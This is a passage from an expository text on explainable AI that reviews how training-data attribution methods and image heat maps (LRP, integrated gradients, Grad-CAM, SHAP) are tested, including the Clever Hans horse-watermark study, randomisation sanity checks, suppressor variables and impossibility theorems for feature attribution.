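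Inverting H is also impossible for a language model, so researchers replace it with something simpler. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such shortcuts, the crudest of which ignores H and just compares gradients. They trained one small language model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentence that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself") or stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They used test cases that only the first model got right, so they knew where the ability came from and could check whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the shortcut. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier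 work in which a plain keyword search was better than an influence method at finding the documents that stated a fact. But a document can influence an answer without stating it, so keyword search is not necessarily better at finding what the model learned from.

Methods for tracing training data also disagree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven language models. Some used gradients, some the model's internal states, some a separate program's measure of similarity in meaning, and some word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded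 65 per cent only between word overlap and similarity in meaning. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's training data.

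## Does a heat map show what the network has learned?

When heat maps disagree, there is usually no known right answer to compare them with, because people ask for a heat map when they don't know what the network relies on. Even so, heat maps have led researchers to discoveries, the best known of which concerns horses, that they could then confirm by other means.

### A watermark on horse photographs

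*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics from small patches of a picture and applies a linear formula to them. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures) of 82 and 80 per cent. From these scores alone, a reader would have assumed that both models recognised horses.

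Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compute heat maps for both models. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but on certain photographs the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues went back to the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had been using the collection for almost a decade without noticing them.

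The researchers only suspected at this point that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, so they tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. These edits prove that the model relied on the tag, even without a heat map. The heat map was useful for choosing which of an enormous number of possible edits to try.

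People often tell this story about a neural network, but the neural network in the original experiment did not use the watermark. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated the experiment with the neural network VGG16 and a variant of LRP that produces a range of maps to reflect uncertainty about the network's weights. On one horse photograph, the watermark had high relevance even at the low end of that range. This suggests that neural networks can learn the same shortcut, although a heat map is weaker evidence of this than testing the network on an edited picture.

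The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied had a shortcut of its own. It accepted only square pictures, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. They looked through heat maps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong. Then they used a program to shrink the maps to the same size and group similar ones together. The aeroplane maps formed clearly separate groups, and one group showed relevance on the padding. Aeroplane photographs tend to have plain blue sky at the border, so their padding is plain blue too. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

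Both discoveries are convincing because changing the suspected feature changed the output. But two successes don't show how often heat maps highlight something the network ignores, or miss something it uses. To estimate that, researchers need cases where they know in advance what the map should look like, or at least how it should change.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed a minimum requirement in 2018. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map.

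One way to test this is to scramble the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The experimenter computes a heat map for the trained network, replaces the weights in its top layer with random numbers and computes the map again. They then randomise the next layer down and continue until nothing learned remains, which took 17 stages for one ImageNet classifier. At each stage, they compare the new map with the original, for example by checking whether the pixels still rank in the same order.

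The other way is to shuffle the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 may carry the label 7, and train a new network on them. In this study the new networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of their training pictures, which they could do only by memorising them, and did no better than chance on new pictures. The experimenter then compares the new network's heat maps with those of a normally trained network.

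Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed most clearly. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also hardly changed. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

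Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of a photographed bird after several stages of randomisation. The pixels' ranking by attribution also stayed similar if the experimenters ignored the signs. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So the photograph largely determined which pixels were bright in the map, while whether they counted for or against the class depended largely on the network's training. This follows from the formulas, which give black pixels zero when the baseline is black, so a digit on a black background stands out whatever the network has learned.

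*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* finds that the failed maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A convolutional network with a single layer shows how this can happen. In an evenly coloured area, the same neurons are active around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, a different set of neurons is active and the gradient changes. Even a random filter will therefore trace outlines. A viewer has little reason to doubt such a map, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of why a network answered "bird".

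Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these results reflect the choice of pictures rather than the heat-map methods. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the correct map for an untrained network might well do the same. Similar maps therefore don't show that the method ignores the network.

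Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that came from a particular group of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation thus passed this version of the test, and they conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

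Their experiment shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But with an ordinary photograph of a single bird, the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. A developer debugging a network needs to tell these cases apart, and it doesn't matter much to them whether the method or the photograph is at fault.

Binder and colleagues raise two other objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). The first is that the test randomises the network from the top layers down, so the lower layers initially work as before. If one channel in those layers has a very large value for a given picture, it will probably have a large effect on the output whatever the random weights above it are. A faithful map should then still somewhat resemble the original, but the test penalises that resemblance. The second objection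 is that the test rewards any change in the map, including noise. A map of random speckles explains nothing, but it would get an excellent score because it would be completely different every time.

A recent result also suggests that heat maps can hide differences between trained and scrambled networks. *Playing the Network Backward* compared the backward calculations that produce the maps, and this distinguished the two even where the maps looked similar. The calculations depended on what the network had learned, but the method lost much of that information when it reduced them to one number per pixel.

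The randomisation tests are therefore useful mainly for ruling methods out, and only with images whose correct map should change. Passing them doesn't show that a map highlights the right pixels.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

A more direct approach is to remove the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and see whether the network's output changes. In a deletion test, a program replaces pixels with a filler such as grey, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability the network assigns to the class after each step. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with only filler and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly.

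The usual score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average probability over all the steps. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write the insertion score as

V = (1/|Q|) · Σ over q in Q of p(x with the lowest-ranked fraction q replaced),

where p is the probability of the class and Q is the set of fractions tested. For deletion, the program replaces the highest-ranked fraction instead, and a low score is better.

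These scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they can't show whether the attributions have the right sizes. Sometimes even different orders produce the same scores. In the lender's toy network, removing either the collateral or the savings reduces the successful applicant's score from 1 to 0, so a map that ranks collateral first has the same deletion and insertion curves as one that ranks savings first.

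A more serious problem, which occlusion shares, is that the filler creates pictures unlike any in the training data. If the probability of "dog" falls when a grey patch covers the face, the cause may be the loss of evidence the network was using, or it may be the patch itself. A blurred or black filler has the same problem.

The effect may be large enough to change the rankings. In a comparison by Zimmermann and Loho on the classifier VGG16, a random map scored 3.6 on one deletion measure, where lower is better. Integrated gradients scored 4.8, occlusion 5.2 and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, 6.0. This may be because following a random map removes pieces from all over the picture, which soon stops looking like a photograph. Integrated gradients did beat the random map on another removal measure in the same comparison. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, was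 among the better methods on both measures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, also notes that methods can do well on other measures and still fail randomisation tests.

Zhang and McMillan had a program adjust a heat map directly to make its insertion score as high as possible. The resulting maps scored higher than those from every established method on every network they tested, but they were fragmented and noisy. The procedure could even make a network recognise the target class in a completely black picture.

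Zhang and McMillan identified the channels behind the convolutional networks' original prediction by switching channels off one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the prediction's probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with all of these channels off. If the restored pixels had worked in the same way as the original picture, the score should have collapsed, but about 80 per cent of it remained. The selected pixels were producing the right answer through a different part of the network. A high insertion score therefore shows that certain pixels are enough to produce an answer, but not that the network used them when it saw the whole picture.

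The results also depend on the network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heat maps for a detector that distinguishes real photographs from AI-generated ones, and required each method to beat the best of several trivial controls. No method did so for one version of the detector. That version classified 96 of 100 edited pictures as real, so it almost always gave the same answer and the test had little to measure. Most of the same methods passed for another version.

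Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar pictures. In a remove-and-retrain test, the experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with filler, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on pictures containing the filler, the filler should no longer disrupt its predictions. If accuracy drops further than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels must have contained information that the rest of the picture lacked. The test requires retraining for each heat-map method and each fraction of pixels removed.

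However, this tests a different network. Suppose the original network recognises horses only by a watermark, and a heat map correctly highlights the watermark. When the experimenter removes the watermarks and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy then hardly drops, so a correct map gets a bad score. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a horse, the new network may also learn to recognise the shape of the hole. The text classifiers that Jacovi and Goldberg studied had a similar weakness, since the positions of the highlighted words could reveal the answer.

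### Planting a watermark

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which networks had a reason to learn it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Feature salience* to re-examine the watermark story. A watermark has sharp edges and is often brighter than its surroundings, so the researchers asked whether heat maps highlight watermarks because networks rely on them or only because they stand out.

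Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the class-linked version, a translucent white logo appeared as a watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the class-independent version, the watermark appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermark. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five ways of splitting the data and five random starting points, then tested every network on all three kinds of picture. The table shows the average probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

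| Watermark in training | Tested on class-linked | Tested on class-independent | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Class-independent | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the networks trained on class-linked watermarks learned the shortcut. They had the best result in the table when the watermark was a reliable clue, and the worst when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. The networks in the second row had learned not to be misled by it.

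For the heat maps, Clark and colleagues prepared each test photograph with and without the watermark. They applied integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution (an early relative of guided backpropagation). They then divided the average attribution of the pixels in the watermark by the average for all pixels in the picture. A ratio of 1 means the map doesn't single out the watermark.

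The ratio was not clearly higher for networks that had learned the shortcut, as it should be if heat maps show what a network has learned. It was typically about 2 with the watermark present and about 1 without it, for all three groups of networks. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had been trained with a class-linked or a class-independent watermark explained only 2 or 3 per cent. The difference between those networks was in the expected direction, but someone looking at a single heat map could not notice it.

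When Clark and colleagues included the networks that had never seen a watermark, training explained more of the variation, between 8 and 31 per cent. But these networks had the highest ratios, so the heat maps emphasised the watermark most for the networks that could not have learned anything about it.

An edge filter, which has no access to any network, also highlighted the watermark. The watermark's presence explained 39 per cent of the variation for the filter, and 51 per cent when Clark and colleagues used the brightness of the raw picture as the "heat map". They then reversed how the computer stores colours, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same, and new networks trained on them performed about as well. But the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, and mostly did so for integrated gradients.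 Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark.

The choice of zero as the baseline probably explains much of this. Zero is black in the usual encoding, so a white watermark is as far from the baseline as possible. Reversing the encoding makes zero white, and the watermark almost disappears.

Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole pictures. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and lightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned this shortcut too, and their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer linked to the class. With every method except Deconvolution, the share of attribution assigned to lightness depended mainly on the test picture's brightness.

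These results undermine the common practice of seeing a bright watermark in a heat map and concluding that the network has learned a shortcut. In these experiments the watermark was bright whether or not the network had learned one. The results don't overturn what Lapuschkin and colleagues found about the horse classifier, because that conclusion rests on the edited pictures.

The original horse study also contains some evidence against Clark and colleagues' explanation. If LRP highlights tags because they stand out, it should have highlighted them for the neural network as well as the Fisher vector model. For the neural network, it highlighted the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag left the map unchanged. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for the two models, which might explain some of the difference.

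Clark and colleagues compare attributions with the watermark's role in the training data, but faithfulness concerns its effect on the network's output, which can differ. Networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on ones with class-linked watermarks, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a map that highlights it may describe those networks accurately. Even a network that has learned to ignore the watermark may use its pixels to work out what the fur underneath looks like. A more direct test of faithfulness would compare the attribution in each picture with the change in output when the watermark is removed. Even if the maps are faithful, someone looking for shortcuts still needs to distinguish a network that has learned one from a network that hasn't.

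Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should consistently push the answer towards "dog", while in the other networks it may push either way. Absolute values remove this difference. The randomisation tests suggest that the sign is the part of an integrated-gradients map that depends most on what the network has learned, so signed maps might have separated the networks better. However, many heat maps people see in practice have no signs either.

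The shortcut was also fairly weak. The networks that learned it still scored 0.86 without any watermark, so they must have relied heavily on the animals. A network that depended almost entirely on the watermark might have produced a more distinctive map.

Clark and colleagues could also be criticised for using the default settings for every method. They answer that tuning a method to find a known watermark is usually impossible in practice, because users don't know what they are looking for. This seems right, though users could still try several baselines. A greater limitation is that the study used only small convolutional networks, not transformers, and didn't test occlusion, LIME, the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. The last two had passed the randomisation tests.

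Some evidence suggests that Grad-CAM does better. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained with a white square in the corner of its automobile pictures. The network was 98 per cent accurate with the square present and 63 per cent accurate without it. On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the heat map was on the square 96 per cent of the time for a gradient map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner 56 per cent of the time for the gradient map and 92 per cent for Grad-CAM. Both methods might have highlighted the square just because it was conspicuous, but the corner had nothing conspicuous in it once the square was gone. A more plausible explanation for the Grad-CAM result is what the network had learned about the corner. The experiment tested only one very simple shortcut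 in a fixed position, and it is unclear whether Grad-CAM would do as well in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in the planted-watermark experiments knew where to look, but real users often don't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) assessed whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't know what it was. They planted shortcuts in partly artificial datasets, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and tested heat maps, explanations based on concepts such as "striped", and rankings of the training examples behind an output.

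None of the three was effective when the shortcut was unknown, and they did especially poorly when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can only mark places, and blur is not an object in a particular place. If a map highlights the background, a user may reasonably conclude that the network is responding to the scenery and never think of blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms. Heat maps sometimes made a network appear to depend on a shortcut when it didn't, as you would expect if conspicuous features get high attributions whether or not the network uses them. A developer who trusts such a map may spend time removing a harmless watermark from thousands of pictures and still not find the real fault.

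*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and suggests in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting shortcuts. It compares the explanations of networks that have a shortcut with those of networks that don't. If the two sets differ, the explanations must contain some information about the shortcut. But a developer usually has only one network and no shortcut-free version to compare it with, so that information may be of no use to someone looking at a single heat map.

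Several newer methods try to supply the missing comparison. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take a picture and a text. Its method measures how much of each output comes from the picture, the text and the interaction between them, then looks for cases that differ from the network's usual pattern. A planted marker in the picture raised the picture's average share from 40 to 75 per cent. At a strict threshold, the method flagged every case with a planted picture shortcut and 74 per cent of those with a planted text shortcut, with no false alarms. The user doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, but does need a set of ordinary cases. If nearly every case contained the shortcut, relying on it would be the usual pattern and the method wouldn't flag it.

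*Hide and Seek* (2026) works with concepts instead of pixels. In its experiment, researchers increased the proportion of training pictures that contained a planted shortcut. As the networks relied more on the shortcut, their performance on clean pictures fell, and so did the attributions of the real concepts. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. An established concept-based method had a correlation of −0.84 on the first dataset, so its attributions rose when they should have fallen. A drop in the real concepts' attributions is a warning that the network is using something else, but the developer still has to find out what.

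Grouping heat maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for aeroplanes, can narrow the search for shortcuts. But according to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), such groups show only that the maps vary, and a person has to inspect them to decide whether one reflects a shortcut. The paper's method divides each map into regions, ranks the regions by attribution and scores how closely the ranking matches the pattern expected from a shortcut or from the intended task. The scores help the person decide where to look first, but someone still has to edit the pictures and see whether the network's output changes.

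## What can a reader not conclude from a correctly computed heat map?

Even if the software applied its formula exactly and the marked region did affect the output, some natural conclusions from the heat map don't follow. They depend on facts about the network or its training data that the map leaves out.

### Where, but not what

Two stop-sign classifiers can have the same heat map even though they detect different features. Suppose classifier A outputs 1 if a photograph contains a large red object, and classifier B outputs 1 if it contains an octagon. Software divides a street photograph into a grid of squares, one of which contains the whole stop sign. Replacing that square with grey changes both outputs from 1 to 0, and replacing any other square changes neither. Occlusion therefore gives both classifiers the same map, with one bright square. LIME and Shapley values computed over these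 squares also give identical maps, because the two classifiers agree on every combination of hidden squares.

If someone paints the sign blue, classifier A outputs 0 and classifier B still outputs 1. For a round red no-entry sign, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. A reader who had seen only the map could not have predicted these outputs.

Smaller squares would help here, since covering one corner of the sign spoils the octagon but leaves most of the red. But a finer map is not always enough. For example, suppose two networks each take two pixels, u and v, which are either dark (0) or bright (1). The first computes u + v − uv, which is 1 if either pixel is bright, and the second computes uv, which is 1 only if both are. When both pixels are bright, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each pixel 1/2 in both networks, even though darkening one pixel would leave the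 first network's output at 1 and change the second's to 0. Occlusion gives attributions of (0, 0) for the first network and (1, 1) for the second, so computing more than one kind of map can help.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) tries to identify what the network detected in the highlighted regions. It uses a version of LRP that follows the relevance passing through one chosen neuron or filter, so a user can get a separate heat map for each. It also traces that relevance to filters in lower layers. In one photograph of a bee-eater, a filter that the paper labels "animal on branch" depended on lower filters for feathers, threads or fur, combined with horizontal structures. If a stop-sign classifier had one filter for red and another for octagons, this method could show which of them mattered.

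The labels are a weak point, because a person chooses them after looking at pictures that activate the filter. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, doubt that networks use the same concepts as people. They point out that switching off a neuron that seems to represent wings may hardly change a bird classifier's output. A label such as "red" is therefore a hypothesis, which a user can test by changing the colour of the sign.

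### A marked feature need not predict the target

Readers also can't conclude that a bright feature is related to what the network predicts. A network for diagnosing a disease can give a patient's age a high attribution even if the disease is unrelated to age. A model with two inputs shows how this can happen.

Let the target s be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for everyone else. The first input is a blood-pressure reading, s + d, which depends on the disease and on a disturbance d caused by age. The second input is d itself, and d is unrelated to s. The best model subtracts one from the other:

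f = (s + d) − d = s.

This model is always right. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the two inputs get weights of equal size, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out for the same example. But someone who knew only d could only guess whether a patient has the disease. For a patient with s = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give (4, −3). The second attribution is three times the size of the output, although d has no relation to the disease.

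Statisticians call a feature like d a suppressor. It carries no information about the target by itself, but it helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the attributions for a more realistic version, in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. The best weight for the suppressor, relative to the informative feature, is then

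w₂/w₁ = −c · σ₁/σ₂,

where c is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ measure the spread of the noise in each input. If c is 0.8 and the first input's noise is three times as spread out, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the feature that carries all the information. Looking only at the top-ranked features therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Wilming and colleagues found that the gradient, LRP, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero attribution. Removal tests don't reveal this problem. Setting the second input to zero for the patient above raises the output from 1 to 4, so the high attribution passes the test as faithful.

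Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this makes attributions unreliable for most of their intended purposes. A doctor may reject a good diagnosis because the network marked something irrelevant to the disease. A scientist looking for causes may spend years studying a suppressor. The paper proposes a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the target.

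The argument also applies to hiring. Suppose women score ten points lower than equally able men on a biased aptitude test. A network that predicts ability well will add ten points to women's scores, and an attribution method will mark sex as important. The method would also mark sex as important in a network that simply favoured women. An auditor who saw the attribution for the first network and had the sex column deleted would bring the test's bias back into the decisions.

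One can reply that the attributions describe the model correctly and only the reader's inference is wrong. The model does subtract the second input, so changing that input alone changes the output. Freiesleben and König defend explanation methods in a similar way, though they were not writing about suppressors. They argue that the methods "do nothing wrong" because each describes one aspect of a model and leaves out others.

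Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right attribution depends on the purpose. They compared Shapley values computed with independent fillers and with likely ones. In a model of loan defaults, setting each applicant's top-ranked features to the average lowered the predicted risk much faster when the ranking came from independent fillers. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the values computed with likely fillers identified more of those 40 genes.

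However, likely fillers can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In a model that predicted death within five years, they gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it was correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. Wilming and colleagues show that likely fillers also still give a suppressor credit for what it adds once the other feature is known.

Haufe and colleagues question whether it is clear that the model "uses" the suppressor. When a patient gets older, d rises in both inputs and the output stays the same. Across all patients, the output is unrelated to d. But the output does change if someone edits one input column and leaves the other as it was, so whether the model "uses age" depends on which kind of change is meant.

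The reply seems correct but incomplete, because it doesn't tell the reader how to make the right inference. If the two inputs were instead a borrower's income and debts, unrelated to each other and each informative about whether the borrower will repay, the best model might again be the first input minus the second. The formula, the input values and the attributions could all be identical to those in the medical example, yet this time the second feature does predict the target. No method that examines only the network and the input can distinguish the two cases, so a reader also has to know something about the data.

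Some methods do use the data. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the medical example, this assigns 1 to the blood-pressure reading and 0 to the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) provides test data for checking whether a method avoids suppressors, and many popular methods did poorly on it.

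But requiring an association with the target can also exclude features that matter. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two independent coin flips and a target that is 1 when exactly one coin lands heads. Neither coin alone predicts the target, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property would mark neither coin. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also stresses that variables can jointly carry information that none carries alone. The requirement could therefore exclude relevant genes in one of Haufe and colleagues' own examples of scientific discovery, a disease that depends on a complex interaction of genes.

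Ewald and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know. A doctor might ask whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, whether it adds anything to all the other measurements, or whether a cheaper set of tests could replace it. A single importance score can answer at most one of these questions.

### What would happen if the feature changed?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a class of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a positive attribution for a feature doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the score. A loan applicant who sees a positive attribution for savings will probably still conclude that saving more would raise theirs.

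Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. The user considers two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and chooses between them from the attributions alone. The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, or its average over several baselines. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of functions that each take a different feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

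Two conditions must also hold. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the interval the user is asking about, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside it too. Second, the set of possible networks must include, for either answer, networks that fit that answer inside the interval and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

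Under these conditions, every rule for choosing an answer from the attributions satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the lowest probability, across networks, that the rule picks the first answer when it is true. Sensitivity is defined the same way for the second answer. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and always answering "it rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1. So no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

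A network with one input shows the idea of the proof. Let the applicant's savings be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the network does in between. The network f(x) = x gives an attribution of 1, and its score rises with savings. Now take

f(x) = 3x − 4 · max(0, x − 1/2).

This score also goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1, so the attribution is again 1. But the score peaks at x = 1/2 and is falling at x = 1, so the applicant would lower their score by saving more. In general, we can keep a network's behaviour near the input fixed and change it further away to give the attribution any value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a network can depend on savings and ignore the rest.

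The same construction shows that a feature can have an attribution of zero even when the output is very sensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The Shapley values alone could not establish this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was false.

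The theorem limits what a user can infer from the output of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Sarpong and Commey describe it differently, as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem does not cover several methods and questions. If the network is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and in the savings example it is 1 for the first network and −1 for the second. Occlusion is outside the theorem because it isn't complete. It correctly gives the effect of changing a feature to the filler value, but that may be of little use to someone considering a different change. Integrated gradients still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, if the user wants to know that.

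Users can also skip attribution and run the network on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to tell whether a network responds to a watermark covering ten pixels. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent effect from a 5 per cent change, without false alarms. This is a lot of computation for one question, but the guarantee doesn't depend on a baseline.

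The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the networks people actually train have the same problem. They first analysed simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether a feature's attribution showed if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because the experiment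 tested only single pixels, and people who look at a heat map usually want to know about a whole region.

Even a correct prediction about the network's output may be wrong about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that causes a symptom. Treating the symptom may change the network's diagnosis without affecting the disease. Similarly, a borrower may raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. This is a problem for a bank that bases its advice on attributions, though not for a borrower who only wants the loan.

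A reader also can't assume that the ranking of features will stay the same when the network is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a lender's records contain income and income tax, which carry nearly the same information. One network may rely mostly on income and an equally accurate one mostly on tax. If the lender replaces one with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, even if hardly any applicant gets a different decision.

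### Why this class rather than that one?

An ordinary heat map explains the score of one class. But someone looking at a photograph that a network labelled "husky" may want to know why the network didn't label it "shih-tzu". The alternative the user has in mind is called the foil.

A heat map for one class can mislead a reader about why the network chose that class over another. Suppose a dog's legs add 3 to the husky score and its eyes add 1. For the shih-tzu score, the legs also add 3, but the eyes subtract 1. The map for "husky" is brightest on the legs, but the legs support both breeds equally, and the husky's lead of 2 comes entirely from the eyes.

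*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies such questions by whether they involve a foil and whether they concern a single class or a group of classes. Software can answer each question by applying an existing method to a different combination of scores.

| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | husky |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | husky − shih-tzu |
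| Why husky and not another dog? | husky − sum of the other dogs |
| Why dog? | sum of all dogs |
| Why dog and not cat? | sum of all dogs − sum of all cats |

For the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the contrastive map is one class's map minus the other's. In the example, this gives the legs 0 and the eyes 2. For Grad-CAM, Elisha and colleagues also leave out the last step, which sets negative values to zero. They do this because regions that favour the foil are informative too. A contrastive map still shows only a location, so a reader would not know whether the colour or the shape of the eyes mattered.

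Elisha and colleagues then tested how faithfully existing methods answer these questions. They used two convolutional networks, two transformers and three collections of photographs, with a new removal score for each of four kinds of question. To score answers to "why this class and not that one?", they black out the pixels that favour the foil, in steps from 10 to 90 per cent of the picture, and measure how far the original class then leads. For questions about groups of classes, they similarly track the probabilities of all the classes in the group.

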